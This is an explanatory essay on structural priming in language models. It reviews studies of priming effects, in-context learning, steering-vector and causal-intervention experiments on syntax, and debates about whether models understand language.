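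In GPT-2 Large, priming became weaker for passive and DO targets and turned negative for active and PO targets. Sinclair and colleagues call this result asymmetrical, but by their own definitions it is biased and so does not count as evidence of structural priming. They still conclude that the model's encoding of structure depends partly on whether a sentence makes sense.

The 2024 regression seems to contradict this. Jumelet and colleagues found that priming was stronger when the congruent prime was more surprising, which matches the inverse frequency effect in people. They also measured each model's preference for the PO or DO form of each verb, and found stronger priming when the prime used the verb's less preferred form. The models preferred PO for most verbs, so DO primes were usually less expected, which may partly explain the skew towards DO.

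The inverse frequency effect does not necessarily mean that nonsense sentences will produce strong priming, even though they are surprising. The regression left out the implausible primes and included only sentences that were meant to make sense.

The coefficients also suggest that the conflict is smaller than it looks. For PO targets, higher surprisal of the PO prime raised the PE (0.39), while higher surprisal of the DO prime lowered it (−0.26). For DO targets, higher surprisal of the DO prime raised the PE (0.42), while higher surprisal of the PO prime lowered it (−0.33). The PE therefore depended mostly on how surprising a prime was compared with the same content in the other form. A nonsensical prime, such as one in which an iron throws a hero, is odd in either form. If both versions become more surprising by one standard deviation, the regression predicts a net increase of only 0.13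 for PO and about 0.08 for DO. A modest harmful effect of nonsense could easily outweigh that increase.

An unexpected structure therefore probably strengthens priming, and an incoherent meaning probably weakens it. This is still a conjecture, because the two studies also used different models and scored different parts of the target. Adding the implausible primes to the regression would test it directly.

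### Priming as learning from context

Psychologists take the inverse frequency effect as a sign of learning from prediction errors, but the models' weights stayed fixed in these studies, so they could not learn in the usual sense. Models can still change their behaviour in response to examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that reads several English words with their French translations, for example, will often translate the next word without further training. Jumelet and colleagues describe priming as a simple form of in-context learning, with the prime as the example. Sinclair and colleagues also linked the two when they found that priming increased with the number of primes.

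One theory holds that in-context learning works like gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights during training according to the size of its errors. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) used structural priming to test this. If a model somehow computes an error as it reads an example, it should show the inverse frequency effect. Language models did show the effect, and larger models showed it more strongly. Zhou and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is a type of error-driven learning, at least in the case they studied. Sinclair and colleagues had likened priming in models with fixed weights to leftover activation, but this result blurs the distinction between leftover activation and learning.

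Another possible explanation is that models imitate human writers. Jumelet and colleagues point out that people's own inverse frequency effects leave patterns in the text that language models train on. A model could have learned from this text that writers tend to repeat an unusual structure, without computing any error when it processes one. Larger models might imitate this habit better, so the effect of size is consistent with both explanations. Jumelet and colleagues suggest training models on text whose statistics the researchers control. If the effect appeared even when the text lacked this pattern, imitation could not be the cause.

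### Models and people on the same sentences

Most of these studies compare new results from models with older results from people who had read or heard different sentences. "Structural priming in humans and large language models", which Sinclair, Klimovich-Gray, Jumelet, Adamian and Konopka published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026, compares people and models directly. In a 2024 talk, *Are Language Models good models of human linguistic behaviour?*, Sinclair had previewed work that tested people and models on the same sentences, and mentioned differences between their behaviour at the "macro" and "micro" levels.

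Pucci and colleagues report that models in the 2026 comparison predicted human priming less well when prime and target shared function words. This fits the earlier evidence that repeated function words affect models more than people. They also report that priming effects on individual items can differ substantially between people and models, even in direction. A model could therefore match people's average priming but predict their responses to a particular sentence poorly.

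Better models may not close this gap. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this partly to models having a stronger short-term memory than human readers. That might also help explain the result for function words, since a model can keep track of every "the" and "to" in the prime, while people tend to forget the exact wording of a sentence soon after they have understood it.

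## What priming shows about internal representations and understanding

### From a rise in probability to a representation

Sinclair and colleagues infer what a language model represents internally from the probabilities it outputs. In their dative pairs, only structure links the congruent prime to the target, so if the target is more probable after that prime than after the incongruent one, the difference in structure must be responsible. The model's weights stay fixed, so the prime can affect the prediction only through the internal states the model computed while processing it. Those states must therefore contain information about the prime's structure, and the model must have used that information to predict the target.

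The weak point is the word "structure", which could still mean phrases, the order of roles or the order of word classes.

Unlike probing, priming detects only information that the model uses. But a diagnostic classifier examines a particular layer and word, whereas the Priming Effect (PE) doesn't show where the information is stored, what format it takes or how the model computes with it. A Transformer keeps its states for earlier words and uses them as it processes later ones. The PE would be the same whether the model summarised the prime's structure at the full stop or used the states for the prime's individual words when it reached the target's verb.

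Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not reveal "what the mechanics of the boosting or suppressing effects are". They could not tell whether a repeated word makes prime and target match better on a single structural representation or raises the target's probability through a separate mechanism. They also left open how plausibility interacts with structure and how much the frequency of each construction in the training data contributes to uneven priming.

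### Why a null result is weak evidence

The absence of priming does not show that a model lacks grammar. To show priming, a model has to represent the prime's structure, keep that information available after the full stop, and use it when predicting the next sentence. If it fails to do any of these, the PE will be about zero.

Whether a model uses the prime depends on its training. Writers often repeat structures from one sentence to the next, and a model can learn this pattern from running text but not from shuffled sentences. Sinclair and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about grammar from their two LSTMs, which were trained on shuffled sentences. One came from a 2018 study by Gulordava and colleagues, which found that such networks could make verbs agree with distant subjects even in nonsensical sentences, so a model can be sensitive to structure within a sentence without showing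 priming between sentences.

A null result would be more informative if the model had been trained on running text and had been shown to carry other information, such as individual words, from one sentence to the next. Even then, an average effect near zero could come from positive effects for some items cancelling out negative effects for others.

### Replacing the prime with a vector

The questions about location and format require causal interventions, in which researchers change a model's internal state and check whether its output changes as predicted. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, did this for priming, using dative sentences adapted from PRIME-LM. They reported results for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, and found the same pattern in two smaller Llama models.

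The team gave the model one or more primes with the same verb and form, followed by another sentence of that kind. They recorded the internal state at the last sentence's verb, where either PO or DO can follow. They averaged ten such states to form a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. They then presented target sentences without primes and added the vector at the verb.

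From layer 5 onwards, a classifier could distinguish vectors from PO and DO primes almost perfectly. At layer 10, however, both kinds of vector could still push the model's preference in the same direction. From layer 15 onwards, vectors from PO primes increased the preference for PO targets with all 22 verbs, and vectors from DO primes reduced it. Probing can mislead in such cases because it detects information well before the layers where that information can produce priming.

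The researchers then edited verb bias, meaning how strongly a verb favours one form over the other. They reduced each vector to 50 coordinates, z, and fitted a regression that predicts the bias from β₀ + β·z. To move this prediction from η to a chosen value η*, they made the smallest change to the coordinates that would do it:

Δz = (η* − η) β / ‖β‖²

Suppose there are only two coordinates, β is (3, 4) and the prediction has to rise by 5. The change is then (0.6, 0.8), because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. In the main experiment, the team limited the change to the five most influential coordinates.

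With unedited vectors, prime verbs that favour PO pushed the targets further towards PO. When the team reversed each verb's bias, so that 0.8 became 0.2, the relationship reversed too. When they gave every verb the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. The model therefore uses this graded information when it predicts a form.

This work describes part of the mechanism missing from the 2022 paper. It locates a state that can produce priming by itself and identifies one property that makes the effect stronger or weaker. It does not explain why repeating a verb increases priming, because the team excluded targets with the same verb as the prime. They also did not test implausible primes.

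The vectors also did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. A PO prime is more surprising with a verb that favours DO, so it should push the model harder towards PO, but the unedited vectors had the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues then tested whether these vectors encoded prediction error, which they defined as the verb's PO bias minus 1 for a PO prime and as the PO bias itself for a DO prime. For verbs left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual error peaked at 0.91.

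That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the error is always negative after a PO prime and positive after a DO prime. If the correlation covers all 44 combinations of verb and form, a regression using only the prime's form would reach about 0.87. Zhou and colleagues caution that the prime's structure partly dominates this measure. They found that editing the error changed the model's preferences from layer 15, but adding the vectors did not make the model use the error in the expected way. They compare the vectors to residual activation and suggest that the learning component may involve a change to the model's computation, which a single added vector cannot reproduce.

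### A mechanism shared between constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether different constructions rely on the same internal mechanism. They used causal interventions rather than priming to test an idea that Prasad and colleagues had reached through priming, that models represent different types of sentence with a gap in similar ways. They examined seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked", in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

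"I know who the man liked" can end there, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". The researchers searched for a direction in the model's internal state that controls this difference. If b is the state for the sentence they want to change, s the corresponding state for the other sentence and a the direction, the edited state is:

b + (s·a − b·a)a

This replaces the part of b that lies along a with the corresponding part of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The team adjusted a through training until the edit produced the other sentence's continuation. They then tried directions learned from some constructions on a construction left out of training.

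The directions transferred to the new constructions. In single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger than in two control tasks at every position tested. One control used verbs with and without objects, which lead to the same choice between a full stop and "him" but involve no displaced phrase. The directions therefore did more than make a full stop more likely.

However, the shared mechanism was not fully abstract. Transfer was weaker when the displaced phrase referred to a person in one sentence and a thing in the other, although standard accounts treat the syntax of both sentences as the same. Transfer from one-clause to two-clause sentences was also weak, dropping at the first verb and recovering only towards the second. Boguraev and colleagues point out that human grammar may be equally fuzzy, so imperfect transfer does not necessarily mean that the models lack grammatical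 rules.

The study is most relevant to the 2022 paper's question about training data. Rarer constructions tended to benefit more from mechanisms learned on other constructions, and common ones tended, more weakly, to supply those mechanisms. This pattern is suggestive at best, since the study covered only seven constructions and there were some clear exceptions. It also does not explain the uneven priming of datives or of actives and passives. The effect of swapping a person for a thing might also help explain why similar words strengthen priming, if models store such features together with structure, but the researchers did not test this.

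### Sentence structure against linear order

The 2022 paper also asked whether models represent a sentence as a hierarchy of phrases or as a sequence. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approached this by asking how a list of numbers could represent structure at all. If a network simply added up its vectors for the words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. They propose that networks combine each word with its position, or role:

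E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, while W and b convert the sum into a vector of the right size. Roles can be grammatical ("subject") or linear ("second word from the left"). To compare these proposals, the researchers fit the equation to a network's internal states, replace the real states with the results and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

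They first studied the models' states at the full stop ending a sentence, where a model that reads from left to right has seen the whole sentence. The full stop also separates prime from target in PRIME-LM. They trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from the full-stop states of seven models, including GPT-2 XL, which had shown priming for all four structures in 2022. Roles based on linear position worked much better than syntactic roles, even when the separate network had to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

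If priming depends on a summary at the full stop, it may carry over mostly word order. However, the experiment used a new network to read these states, so it shows what they contain, but the language models may not use that information. Syntax could also be stored at other words.

The team's second set of experiments does test whether the model uses this information. They edited the internal states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while it converted sentences into the passive or the present tense. One edit moved "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian". Another did the same in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Both edits moved the fifth word to eighth place, but the grammatical positions involved were different. If the model tracked only word order, the two edits would be interchangeable.

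Edits succeeded in 94 to 100% of cases when the sentence structure matched. When it did not match, they succeeded in at most 7% of cases for sentences with prepositional phrases, but in up to 61% for some sentences with relative clauses. The model clearly used sentence structure, though in some sentences linear order was often enough.

These results show that a language model can represent grammatical position and use it, but not that this information carries over from a prime to the next sentence. A model has to work out which phrase is the subject to convert a sentence into the passive, but it doesn't have to do so when reading a prime. Applying the same kind of edit to a prime and measuring the change in the target's probability would test whether the information carries over.

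The study also addresses whether the grammar that language models learn implicitly resembles the explicit sentence diagrams of older, rule-based systems, a question Jumelet raises in his thesis. Across 31 types of edit to GPT-OSS, covering arithmetic, logic and code as well as language, the average success rate was 90.3%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate a system of symbols without implementing one exactly.

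### Structure as a prerequisite for understanding

Sinclair and colleagues make only a limited claim about understanding, calling abstract structural information a "prerequisite" for good performance on tasks that require language-understanding skills. Evidence that a model has this information therefore does not establish that it has those skills.

Whether a model needs to represent grammatical structure depends on the task. If it still does well on a test with the words shuffled, that test does not require structure.

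Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) raises a stronger objection to inferring understanding. It defines meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argues that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. In the paper's thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people exchanging messages. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it doesn't know what the words refer to. Such an octopus could still show structural priming, since priming requires only sensitivity to form.

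The argument applies directly to GPT-2, which learned only from text. It applies less clearly to models that also learn from images or the results of their actions, because Bender and Koller limit their claim to training on form alone. Some philosophers also reject their definition of meaning. If a word's meaning lies partly in its relations to other concepts, as Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022, text could supply at least some of that meaning.

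Kyle Mahowald, who also worked on the filler-gap study, had earlier worked with Anna Ivanova and others on *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), which drew a related distinction between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people's intentions. They based the distinction partly on evidence that people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can often still reason. Priming is evidence of formal competence, so even stronger priming would not show that a model could follow an argument.

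Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that what models visibly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, implies knowledge, beliefs and understanding. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting words, because a low-level description of a system does not rule out a mental one. A possible reply comes from Bender and Koller's thought experiment, in which the islander makes sense of the octopus's messages by reading meaning into them. The dispute is therefore about whether what models do counts as answering a question at all, and priming cannot settle it because both sides can accept that models represent grammar.

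### Zuidema's statements

Zuidema's published remarks mostly concern how models work and how researchers could find out. In the University of Amsterdam's *How do you humanise talking machines but without the bad parts* (2023), he said that language models store knowledge in a form people cannot readily understand, and said of their parameters that "we don't know what those numbers mean". He described tools for detecting how a network represents numbers, or the difference between "The trains are running" and "The trains are not running", and hoped they would help researchers correct mistakes in reasoning. His team had also trained models on logic puzzles to find out how they solved them, but had succeeded only with very simple puzzles.

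He also called logical reasoning one of the biggest challenges for language models. The article's example was ChatGPT answering that if five T-shirts took five hours to dry in the sun, 30 would take 30 hours. That part is now out of date, since GPT-OSS solved 76% of syllogisms and more than 96% of arithmetic problems in the experiments by McCoy and colleagues.

His general approach is older than ChatGPT. In an interview with the Dutch newspaper Trouw (2020), he argued that people should accept neural networks as black boxes and develop ways to study them. He said that requiring every system to be "explainable by design" would make them worse, and proposed making them "explainable by hard work" instead. He compared this to drug research, which can produce effective antivirals before anyone knows in detail how they work.

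Zuidema did not say in either interview whether language models understand language. He comes closest in the 2022 paper, written with his three co-authors, where a footnote says that a model that always prefers plural verbs "can't be said to understand the task". Understanding in that sense means responding correctly to the relevant distinction, which is much less than Bender and Koller require.

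In the introduction to his 2022 blog post, written with help from Sinclair, Zuidema and Fernández, Jumelet asks whether models understand language as humans do and suggests that "priming may provide answers". The answers in the post concern grammar. In a separate interview for the university's 2023 article, Fernández said that people learn language in contact with physical reality, and that she expected models that also learn from images to learn it better.
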